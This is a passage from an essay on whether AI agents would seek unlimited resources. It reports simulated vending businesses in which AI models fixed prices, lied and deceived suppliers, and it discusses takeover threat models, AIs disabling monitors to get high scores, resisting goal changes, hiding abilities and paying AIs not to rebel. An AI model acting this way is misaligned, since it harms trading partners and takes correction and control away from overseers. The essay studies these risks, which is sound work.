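*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 and its main competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, ran simulated vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and emailed one another under pseudonyms. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) details one deal. All three paid $1.50 for a bottle of water, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell it for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 matched the price, and GPT-5.6 Sol then demanded that management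 fine or disqualify Opus 5. Management answered every message with the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

The agents were free to collude, and the cartel collapsed because of a rival's greed. But they also had reason to think that nothing real was at stake, because they knew the other traders were AI models and their assignment was to earn more than those models. An agent that recognises a game may treat deception as part of playing it, as a poker player does. It might behave better with real customers, or it might fail to distinguish real business from a game.

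Models given the same assignment have behaved very differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three earlier Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to Futurism, one of the Claude models in these tests sent its rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often than the earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes similar conduct in Fable 5, which formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The three newest models in the table, tested in September 2026, did not collude, but all deceived suppliers.

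So a profit goal alone does not determine how an agent treats others. Each model's training also matters, which supports Thorstad's view that an agent can pursue a goal without adopting every means that would serve it. But this restraint weakened again from one model to the next, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on it.

Fable 5 also produced the clearest case of seeking power as a means. It planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Its score depended on money, so controlling the competitor was useful only as a way to earn more. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. The game had too little to control to show how far the agent would have taken this strategy.

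It is also unclear how much dishonesty increases earnings. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but Andon Labs found another likely cause for the lower earnings. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often and could lose track of more. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5.

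Most of the newer business simulations also score agents narrowly. *AutoVend* (2026) reviews tests set in online shops and a supermarket, and finds that they judge sellers mainly by accumulated economic results. Developers who trained an agent on such a score would be like the dairy breeders who counted only milk and butterfat. The agent would be rewarded for a lie that raised its balance unless someone read its emails and caught the lie.

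### Agents that lose money

An agent may be more tempted to make harmful choices when its business is in trouble. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated companies run by agents with a budget and a goal of making money. Many companies went bankrupt, often through ordinary coordination failures. The pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose and how often, and the options included illegal trade on the dark web. Agents often made harmful choices, but the researchers had made those choices easily available. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what agents may do when offered harmful options than of whether they would seek them out.

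Andon Labs has since let agents run businesses with real money. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own companies and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, which ruled out some ways to profit at other people's expense. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. One of them, a shop called Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

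GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent $65 per business on advertising and lost an average of $89. Three days is too short to tell whether more advertising would have paid off, and a model with poor business sense could get the same result as a prudent one. But a profit target rewards spending little when each further dollar brings back less than a dollar. If Andon Labs had ranked the models by sales alone, the models would have had a reason to spend the full $1,000.

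## Would prices, diminishing returns and satisfied demand stop an AI?

High costs, poor returns and customers who already had enough did much to restrain farmers and miners. Whether they would restrain an AI depends on what it has to pay for and whether it could ever have enough of what it wants. An AI that runs a shop for profit, for example, has the same reason to stop expanding as a maize grower, because its profit falls once another dollar of spending brings in less than a dollar.

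### A buyer with no other use for money

A price restrains a buyer who has to pay it and has other uses for the money. This includes an AI with a profit target, since every dollar it saves counts towards the target. An AI whose only target is making paperclips has no other use for the money, so a price would not restrain it in this way even if it paid for its steel instead of taking it. With $1 million, it would buy 1,000 tonnes of steel at $1,000 a tonne, or 500 tonnes at $2,000. Whatever the price, it would keep money only to invest it and buy more steel later.

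The AI would then be limited by its budget, which could grow. Suppose it starts with 0.001 percent of the world's wealth and reinvests everything at 10 percent a year, while total wealth grows by 3 percent. Its share reaches 10 percent after about 140 years. Growth would probably slow before then, because the AI would bid up the price of whatever it bought and run short of investments that good. But unlike a human investor, it would not spend any of its returns on a house, a family or a charity.

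Diminishing returns don't stop a producer whose inputs are free, as the example of land with a square-root yield showed. They would stop an AI only if it had to give up something it valued for each further unit, or if its goal had a ceiling beyond which more resources added nothing.

Satisfied demand limits sellers. An AI that managed dairy farms for profit would face the same limit as human farmers, because people drink only so much milk. However, an AI that sought profit in general could put its money into another product, much as maize growers found a new market in fuel. People also find more to buy as they get richer. The paperclip machine doesn't need buyers, because its only goal is to make paperclips.

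### How fast factories could multiply

Even an agent with no costs to cover and no limit to what it wants would need time to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tries to estimate how much. Binder argues that once machines do all the work, growth depends on how fast the economy's equipment can reproduce itself. He calculates that speed from government input-output tables, which record what each industry needs from the others to make its products. If a set of factories can replace whatever wears out and also make a full copy of itself in a year, the economy doubles every year.

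*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Forethought's summary of Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, gives Binder's main result as a doubling time of about a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Binder doesn't think scarce raw materials are a hard barrier, though he discusses thermodynamic limits on the speed of growth. A reader who reposted the interview on a forum liked the analysis but thought it showed only that such growth is possible, rather than likely. For comparison, electricity use at AI-focused data centres doubles about every 20 months at its 2025 pace.

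An AI that builds more slowly would take longer to reach its final level of resource use, but that level would be the same. An operation that uses a millionth of the world's energy and doubles every year would need about 20 years to use as much as the whole world does now. If each doubling took three years, it would need about 60. The extra 40 years could matter a great deal to people trying to stop it.

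Shortages of particular parts also slow growth for a while. In *How fast could robot production scale up?*, Epoch AI reports that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. The current supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, would limit production to roughly 500,000 robots a year. At the recent pace, output would reach that limit in about two and a half years. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, and the supply of scarce data-centre parts will probably grow in the same way.

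AI might also speed up production before there are many robots. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume that individual workers become twice as productive, that better-run organisations triple output, and that twice as many people do manual work. These are rough guesses, and multiplying them compounds any error. They then expect growth to accelerate, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before its growth rate doubles. A commenter on the paper objects that they may underestimate how long a solar-powered factory needs to copy itself, since its energy supply limits how fast it can do so.

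### What greater capability changes

A more capable agent can usually get the same resource at lower cost, so it will take more before cost makes it stop. Cheaper boat-days had this effect in the model of an unregulated fishery, as did engines and factory ships in whaling. If cost is the only thing holding an AI back, the amount it leaves untouched today is therefore a poor guide to what a stronger one would leave.

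When an agent can complete its goal, greater capability reduces the resources it needs. The American dairy herd, for example, shrank as each cow gave more milk. An AI whose only goal was to keep one building at 20 degrees would need less energy as it got better at the job.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to reach a related conclusion. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may have little predictive value, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether an AI would gain more from a data centre or a port might depend on whether it wants to compute or ship goods. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, presumably because controlling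 both the data centre and the port is better for almost any goal than controlling only one.

### Can an AI have enough?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a powerful AI would probably never have enough. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare wanting oxygen with wanting to improve the world. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land keeps an ever-growing stock of oxygen canisters. Improving the world has no such end point, so a person who wants both can always use more resources, however much oxygen they have. By the same reasoning, an AI with a hundred goals would want everything if just one of them were insatiable, and an AI with messier goals is more likely to have one like that.

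They argue that even a goal that sounds finite could have this effect if the AI is never certain that it has achieved the goal. An AI that cares only about painting one car red could always use more energy to check the colour and build defences to stop anyone from ever repainting the car.

How far this argument applies depends on whether the AI cares about anything else. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the car won't stay red, and each unit of resources halves the remaining risk. The first unit lowers the risk by half a percentage point. The twentieth lowers it by about one in 100 million, but an AI that cared about nothing else would still use it. Now suppose the AI also values leaving each unit of resources unused, one-millionth as much as it values a red car. It would use 13 units and stop, because the fourteenth would lower the risk by less than one in a million.

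So a very weak competing value can be enough when the main goal is nearly complete. It does much less against a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible, where each additional unit adds the same value. The competing value either outweighs that gain from the start or never does. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the insatiable goal to outweigh the competing value. They argue that leaving humanity alone would set the AI back only a little, but that it would still need a reason to accept the loss. They compare this to chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people try to protect them, because other people want the land and the wood. But Thorstad objects to arguments of this kind that a resource can be useful for an agent's goal without the agent pursuing that resource.

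Critics of the argument also point out that an agent can maximise a utility function without seeking all resources. The function can score the agent's own actions, or only the outcomes in a small domain, instead of the state of the whole world. Omohundro's chess robot had reason to steal because its score depended on winning by any means. Real chess programs play far better than any human, but they choose only among legal moves, so theft is never an option.

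A similar rule could work for an AI that trades shares. The AI would be scored against a hypothetical trader who seeks only profit. When that trader would make a legal trade, the AI scores 1 for making the same trade and 0 otherwise. When the trader would break the law, the AI scores 1 for doing nothing. The AI can be as shrewd as the best lawful trader, but stealing capital doesn't raise its score. It is still a perfectly consistent maximiser, so rationality alone doesn't require an agent to take everything.

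That proves such an agent is possible, but developers would still have to build it. Profit is easy to measure from a bank balance, while deciding whether each action was acceptable takes longer and requires a judge the AI can't fool. A developer might train one model to pursue profit and a second to copy only its acceptable actions, which could mean paying for two training runs. It is also harder to define the limits of the task when an AI runs a company for years than when it plays chess. The dispute is therefore largely about which goals training will produce, which utility theory can't determine.

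Even a limit on an AI's demand for resources would not guarantee safety if the limit were high. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI content with one solar system might still choose ours. It might also make the Earth uninhabitable while collecting its first resources, or treat people as a threat because they could build a rival AI.

### Paying an AI that is averse to risk

A strong preference for safe small gains over risky large ones could restrain an AI even without a low ceiling on what it wants. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over a 50 percent chance of $100. If it turned out to have bad goals, people could pay it not to rebel.

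Suppose an AI could try to seize 1,000,000 units of resources and would end up with nothing if it failed. If the value it places on x units is simply x, an attempt with a 50 percent chance of success is worth 500,000, and only a larger payment would persuade it to refrain. If the value is x/(x + 1), one unit is worth 0.5 and a million are worth almost exactly 1. The attempt is then worth slightly less than 0.5, and a payment of about one unit is enough. The payment rises with the chance of success:

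| Chance of success | Payment needed if value is x | Payment needed if value is x/(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | about 1 |
| 90% | 900,000 | about 9 |
| 99% | 990,000 | about 99 |
| 99.9% | 999,000 | about 998 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The AI also has to believe that people will pay. If it thinks the chance is only 51 percent, the payment in the first row of the last column rises from 1 unit to about 50. If it thinks payment is less likely than a successful rebellion, no promise will be large enough.

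Forethought recommends a different formula, in which the value of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). Unlike an AI that follows x/(x + 1), an AI with these values takes no more risks when it is rich than when it is poor. With a 50 percent chance of a successful takeover and a 51 percent chance of payment, it would settle for $394, or about 10 cents a day as a wage if it discounts future money at 10 percent a year. An AI that was much less averse to risk, with 0.000001 in place of 0.01, would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks even this could be affordable, since a day's work by a superintelligence would be worth far more. But an AI that was too averse to risk might steal $10 with near certainty instead of doing honest work for a larger but less certain payment.

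Under the proposal, an AI could want paperclips, as long as it did not value them in direct proportion to their number. An AI that valued them that way, and knew that more resources meant proportionally more paperclips, would accept any gamble that raised the average number. Training it to avoid such gambles would have to change its values, its beliefs about resources or its ability to act on them. Forethought conjectures that its values would change, because the other two changes would make it perform badly elsewhere. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI with no interest in resources might be safer still, but they think it would be hard to produce because many training tasks require acquiring resources.

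They also suggest that people rarely try to take over the world in large part because they are averse to risk. Thorstad's explanation was that most people don't want to rule it. The difference matters for AI because someone who doesn't want power needs no payment to refrain from seeking it, but someone held back only by fear of failing may try once success looks certain.

### Do AI models avoid risk?

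Current models are too willing to gamble for this proposal to work without further training. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and a 50 percent chance of 20. GPT-4.1 switched from the gamble to the fixed amount at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.1 at 9.29. GPT-5.6 switched at 9.49, which counts as neutral towards risk on their scale. Newer models seem more likely to calculate the average payoff and choose the option with the larger one.

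The leading models became more cautious as the sums of money grew. In one gamble, a model could receive either $5 million or $15 million with equal probability. Claude Opus 5 valued this gamble at roughly $8.5 million, about 15 percent below its $10 million average. GPT-5.6 Sol valued it about 8 percent below the average, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24 percent below. An AI with Forethought's recommended values would have traded the gamble for $5,000,069, only $69 more than the worst outcome. The models were cautious, as recommended, but not nearly enough. Caution also doesn't necessarily make a model useful, since the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to choose in a large share of cases.

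These choices were hypothetical and had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they may not predict what an agent does in a real job. When they told models that the tokens would determine something that mattered, such as extra processors for an AI or money for a person, eight of nine models changed at least some of their choices. Nearly all the clear changes were towards caution.

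Researchers can train models to be more averse to risk, though not reliably. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*) wrote descriptions of a character that avoids large gambles but still accepts clearly good ones. For each of four open models of 9 to 31 billion parameters, they gave one copy a description in its instructions and trained another copy to respond the same way without seeing it. The two trained Gemma models ended up nearly as averse to risk as the copies that had the description, while the two Qwen models improved much less.

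The effects of training carried over to some new situations. Gemma models trained to make cautious choices about money also made cautious choices about computing time and, to a lesser extent, human lives. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, the best-trained Qwen models chose as intended 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for versions trained on worked examples. But the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the borderline, and all four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. Thornley co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent test of his idea.

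None of these models had a chance to take over anything. Dhoot and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on small gambles carried over only partly to astronomically large ones. Forethought recommends testing on prizes a hundred times larger than those in training, but concedes that a $100,000 gamble is still very different from a real chance of ruling the world. Nobody can safely include such a chance in training.

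### Satisfying cheap preferences

Developers could also identify an AI's existing preferences and satisfy those that require few resources. Alex Mallen proposes this in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). His main example is an AI that has learned to seek high scores from whatever grades its work. If it can get those scores only by cheating, it has a reason to disable the systems that monitor it. But giving it a high score takes almost no resources, so developers could promise one for every task on which they did not catch it undermining them.

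Mallen compares such preferences to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, and most people would lie or steal if that were the only way to get food, but it does no harm in people who have enough to eat. An AI that no longer needed to pursue a high score might also put more effort into work that people can't easily check, such as safety research.

To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, then adjust the reward until the AI had no clear preference. In theory, an AI with only cheap preferences would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times the probability it assigned to developers continuing to pay. If that probability were 95 percent, the threshold would be about 94 percent.

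The AI first has to reveal what it wants. Mallen tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, offering it either a $50 charitable donation, with $5 more for good work, or a 90 percent chance of something it preferred. The model generally denied having such preferences, though it reluctantly chose the donation in one of two attempts. Mallen made the donation but was unsure how much to believe the denial. An AI might hide a wish for high scores because it expects developers to disapprove.

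Meeting an AI's easily satisfied preferences could also make matters worse. If an AI mostly wanted high scores but had a weaker desire for power, giving it high scores would leave the desire for power as its main motive. The AI might also put less effort into its work once its reward was secure. Developers could train it to keep trying, but that training might teach it to want more than they were giving it, which Redwood Research calls "hedonic adaptation". Similarly, a maize grower limited by demand for food could expand again by selling maize for fuel.

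### When success is nearly certain

Satisfying cheap preferences and training for risk aversion both rely on the AI having something to lose by rebelling, and a much stronger AI might have almost nothing to lose. Under Forethought's formula, $800 is worth 0.9997 on a scale where everything in the universe is worth 1. An AI that was sure of receiving $800 would therefore rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 99.97 percent. That threshold would be hard for today's systems to meet, but perhaps not for an AI far more capable than its developers.

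If such an AI doubted that people would keep paying it, it could value control as the surest way to secure even a small reward, much like the AI guarding its red car. Forethought argues that its recommended values would be stable, since they satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice and repeating a gamble many times gives no reason to abandon them. But stable values would not protect people from an AI that was almost certain to succeed in taking control. Aversion to risk could also lead an AI to wait until it was stronger, skipping the early, clumsy attempts that would have warned people about its goals.

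Thornley and MacAskill accept that their proposal doesn't work for extremely powerful AIs. They want developers to use it earlier, paying less powerful systems to reveal their real goals and to help make later systems safe. Mallen also says that satisfying preferences that require few resources is "not an indefinitely scalable solution", and thinks it is best used with AIs that can't yet overpower their developers.

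## Would rivals, laws and owners stop an AI?

Large companies, like the paperclip machine, pursue a narrow goal, gather money and influence to achieve it, and often care little about the harm they do. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, rewrites the argument for AI catastrophe with corporations in place of AI systems. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) Most of the steps still seem to work. A company told only to maximise revenue might serve its owners well for a time, then use its influence in ways that badly harm society, and it can do far more than any individual. Grace thinks the argument proves too much, because it would also imply that companies will end humanity, which few people expect.

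She expects critics to reply that companies are made up of people who can restrain them, or that companies are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She answers that the argument about AI then depends on those differences and should include them.

### Companies and states

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, by Yudkowsky, lists several such differences. A company the size of Microsoft could have picked its best player for a game of Go in 2010, but its other employees would not have made that player much stronger. Extra staff help with work that divides into parts, such as designing an airliner, but they don't make anyone think faster. An AI might think much faster than people and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

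Companies also lack unity, because their managers have private interests. A manager who had a rival's chief executive murdered would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to other people. Laws and public opinion therefore restrain a company partly through its managers' interests. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no private interests, so laws and public opinion could not restrain it in this way.

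Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, put more weight on how much AI's abilities could grow. They argue that a company employs a small share of humanity and loses much to poor coordination, so it has no clear way to become stronger than everyone else, whereas developers will keep making AI more capable. One reader objected that people will also get better at controlling AI, and may use some AI systems to check others. Modern weapons have made each soldier far more powerful, but no soldier can conquer a country alone.

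The people who work for a company only partly restrain it from doing harm. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), a reply to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that fears about AI really describe capitalism. Alexander writes that Facebook's employees know people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He accepts that a superintelligent AI would resemble companies in this way, but denies that this makes AI safe. Employees probably do more to prevent extreme harm than lesser harm, since even a tobacco company's employees would object to a plan that would kill them.

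States are a better comparison than companies, because the largest states are far more powerful than the largest companies. Their record is also worse. Governments have caused disasters for their own people, built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Companies may seem less dangerous partly because states would not let them own such weapons. States are made up of people, as companies are, so having human members evidently does not rule out catastrophe. But no government has ever ruled the whole world, and rival states are one likely reason.

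### Trade or theft

An AI might leave people their property because it gained more by trading with them. The usual argument for this is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

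| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both goods faster than Sylvania, but its advantage is larger in buns. If it sends Sylvania 30 buns in exchange for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

The example assumes that neither country can rob the other. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that nobody has to pay people they can force to work, or whose resources they can take. Suppose an AI pays a farmer $600 a year for the goods from one hectare, which are worth $1,000 to it. The AI gains $400 a year from this trade. If it could produce goods worth $5,000 a year on the same hectare, it would gain more by seizing the land, unless that cost more than $4,600 a year.

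An AI that could take everything people produce may still have reason to leave them some of it. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that cares nothing for people and is too strong for them to punish or escape. If it takes everything they make, they will produce less in future. Suppose it can either seize 100 units this year and 20 in each later year, or tax people 50 units every year. Taxing gives the AI 50 fewer units this year and 30 more in each later year. It will prefer to tax if it values a unit next year at more than 0.625 of a unit today. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough, because it can have backups and no natural lifespan.

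But an AI's patience also depends on what else it could do with the resources it takes. If it could double them in a year, as Binder's estimate of factory growth suggests it might, a unit taken next year would be worth half a unit taken today. It would then take everything at once, just as the owner of a stock of slow-breeding whales earns more by killing them all and investing the money. Thompson's result also holds only if people make something that the AI could not produce better with the same resources. An AI that could run the farms and mines itself would not lose output by driving people out.

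Even an AI that never stole might pay people too little to live on. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that the principle of comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide their gains from trade. *On comparative advantage and AGI* says the principle also does not guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

Horses show how this can happen. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how they were still indispensable for farming, transport and war in 1910, after decades of rapid technological progress. Tractors and motor vehicles then took over their work, and by 1960 the American horse population had fallen by 85 percent. A horse could still pull a plough, but the work was no longer worth the cost of its feed. Unlike horses, people own land, homes and shares. They could live on the income from these after their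 labour lost its value, as long as someone upheld their property rights.

### When people still have leverage

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) combines these points in a bargaining model in which people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people will give some up only because people help it produce or because they can damage it if the two sides don't reach an agreement. The largest share it would give up equals the part of its output that depends on people plus the part they could destroy.

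Suppose that people need 20 percent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI:

| Output the AI could produce without people | Output people could destroy | Largest share the AI would concede | Enough for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% | Yes |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | No |
| 90% | 15% | 25% | Yes |
| 90% | 1.5% | 11.5% | No |

In the last row, the AI has become ten times as productive while people's ability to do damage has stayed the same. The threat matters less because it now puts a much smaller share of the AI's output at risk.

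People would not necessarily get as large a share as the AI could accept. A strong bargainer would give people only enough to keep them supplying what it needed. If several groups could supply the same thing, they would also undercut one another. Control of a scarce input such as computer chips could therefore protect the group that held it but no one else.

Mohseni assumes but does not prove that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable. That might not happen if new kinds of work for people keep appearing. Technology might also reduce the share people need, so that even a small concession would be enough. An AI that could get all it wanted without affecting anything people had would leave them no worse off.

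Yudkowsky's objection that an AI would need a reason to accept even a small loss applies here too. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If an AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, leaving a gap for us would take the same share of its energy as $77 is of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he doesn't send it to every stranger who wants it. An AI that cared slightly about people would leave the gap if it valued their survival more than what it could do with that energy.

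### What rivals change

The case for expecting an AI to seek power is weaker when rivals stand in its way. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, and finds that power-seeking is easiest to predict in agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

A small example based on one of his proofs shows why. An agent faces four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50 percent, leaving the other three at about 17 percent each. The table shows each agent's best chance of a result it likes.

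| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier | Choose any outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Get one good outcome | 33% | 50% | 100% |

The two agents rank the first two positions differently, so nobody could predict which one an agent would choose without knowing its goals. Absolute power, in the last column, is at least as good as anything else for both of them. Where many powers compete, seeking more is risky and may mean giving up things an agent values, such as a quiet life. Tarsney's result assumes that we know nothing about the agent's goals. He leaves open whether training will produce AIs that dislike power, or that want things people want too.

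Competition between AIs could also let people leave one that takes too much. In another version of Thompson's model, people can move their production from one AI's territory to another's. An AI that took too much would lose future income, so one that valued that income would take less. This works only if people can leave and the AIs don't agree to treat them equally badly. The AI traders in Andon Labs' vending simulations readily formed cartels, though one soon collapsed because a member cheated. Mohseni adds that even strong competition for human partners could not raise people's share above the value of what they contributed.

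*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that other agents would resist a paperclip maker more as it expanded, because each further factory would be a greater threat to the environment. It proposes a market mechanism in which agents state how much each option is worth to them, the option with the highest total value wins, and agents pay for the losses they impose on others. If a factory is worth 5 to the paperclip maker and would cause everyone else a total loss of 3, the paperclip maker builds it and pays 3. If the loss would be 12, the factory is not built.

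Under such a mechanism, the paperclip maker's costs would include much of the damage that ordinary prices leave out. But somebody would have to run it, make the strongest agent obey it and prevent false bids. The mechanism would also have to give people's losses enough weight. If bids depended on wealth, a rich AI could outbid poor people for the land they lived on.

Competition can make people take a resource faster when nobody owns it. A fishing crew that leaves fish to breed mostly benefits other boats, and AIs competing for unclaimed minerals or sunlight would have the same reason to take them first. The AIs might then take everything between them, even if rivals kept any one of them from doing so alone.

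### What a law would need

Rules restrained production when someone could see violations and punish them. Satellites could detect violations of the Soy Moratorium, and a nearly united group of buyers could punish them. Soviet whalers, however, could break international limits for years because their own government filed false reports. A law for AI would need inspectors who did not share in the gains and penalties that mattered to whoever made the decisions.

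The penalties could fall on an AI's owners while they controlled it, or on the AI directly. For the AI, Thompson suggests fines, limits on its electricity or computing power, loss of internet access, or a deposit that it forfeits if it misbehaves. An AI that wanted more resources would have reason to avoid all of these, even if it cared nothing for the law.

To deter an AI, a threat of punishment also has to be believable. Suppose an AI could steal goods worth $10 million. If recovering them and punishing the AI would cost $2 million, the AI should expect people to respond. If that would cost $20 million, people might accept the loss, and if the AI knew this, it would steal the goods. Governments can sometimes solve this problem by committing in advance to punish every serious violation, even at a loss. But that commitment does little to deter an AI that can evade the punishment.

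Mohseni shows how large the expected penalty must be when AI systems compete to grow. For example, well-behaved systems might leave 10 percent of their resources for people, while offenders keep everything. If inspectors catch half of the offenders and confiscate 30 percent of their resources, offenders lose an average of 15 percent, so the well-behaved systems keep more and spread faster. If inspectors catch only 30 percent, offenders lose an average of 9 percent and spread faster. Monitoring will never catch everything, and a rule that shuts down any very capable AI gives even a well-meaning one a reason to hide its abilities.

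If inspectors come from the same population as the AIs they inspect, they become less reliable as offenders spread. In this example, law enforcement collapses once offenders make up more than a third of the population. At exactly a third, inspectors catch only a third of offenders, so the average penalty is 10 percent, the same as an AI loses by behaving well.

Some proposals would give AIs a reason to uphold the law. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, argues that people could live on income from their property if everyone, including AIs, accepted the same law. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would let AIs own property and make contracts, so that an AI that cheated would lose future trade. But their argument doesn't cover the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people.

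AIs might also uphold people's property because they relied on the same rules to deal with one another. That incentive is real, but AIs could apply the rules only among themselves, as European settlers did with property law while they took land from Native Americans. Mohseni argues that once people could no longer enforce the law, it would depend on other AIs that cared about people, or on something in each AI that made it comply.

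### Whether owners could change the goal

Dairy breeders could rewrite the index that guided their selection because cows could not oppose the change. The classic argument about AI is that a capable system would resist changes to its goals. Suppose an AI expects to make a billion paperclips and its owner wants it to make staples instead. The AI would judge the change by its current goal, and switching would mean nearly a billion fewer paperclips. It would therefore give up a great many paperclips to prevent the change.

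This reasoning depends on the AI caring about the distant future and having a reasonable chance of resisting successfully. An AI concerned only with its current task would lose little if its owner changed its goals afterwards. Grace makes a similar point about resources, noting that a chess player who cares mainly about a timed game already under way has no reason to stop and raise money for better training. But Thompson warns that short-sighted goals could backfire in a very powerful AI, because it would have less reason to preserve people's future output.

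Resistance also makes sense only if the AI and its owner want different things. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) describes earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an AI lets a person keep control of its off switch because it shares the person's interests and knows they may have information it lacks. Suppose a plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 units of value and a 40 percent chance of losing 20. Carrying it out regardless loses 2 units on average, while deferring to a person who can foresee the result and will stop a bad plan gains 6. A paperclip-making AI has no such reason to defer, because the person may switch it off for reasons unrelated to paperclips.

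Owners can reduce the problem by choosing what kind of AI to build. Grace argues that customers may not want a system that pursues its goal by any available means. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who look for surprising ways to help the company, and they may likewise prefer AI systems that stick to familiar methods. She imagines systems that work hard to make the retailer Walmart profitable without ever considering a plan to manipulate everyone's brains.

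Jenner and Treutlein reply that familiar methods won't be enough for the hardest jobs. A system must find a new way to do something nobody has managed before, and many new ways could involve gathering resources or manipulating people. Competition can also make jobs harder, as when a candidate must win an election against an opponent with a powerful AI that places advertisements. So owners may have good commercial reasons to want the kind of AI that is hardest to control.

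Yudkowsky gives an early example of an AI getting round an obstacle. During a security test in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had to break into software that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the software itself and made it output the answer. It did not need to resist its owners, and it stayed within the wider system's security boundary. But the same persistence would also help an AI get round a restriction.

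Owners must also want to change a harmful goal. The dairy breeders acted when poor fertility was costing them money, but an AI's owner may profit while other people are harmed. Mohseni notes that if AI remains an obedient tool, everyone else's welfare depends on how much its controllers care about them. Owners who want to keep control should secure it before the AI becomes too powerful to stop, since any limits they negotiated later would reflect its greater strength.

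### Helpers that a paperclip AI could not control

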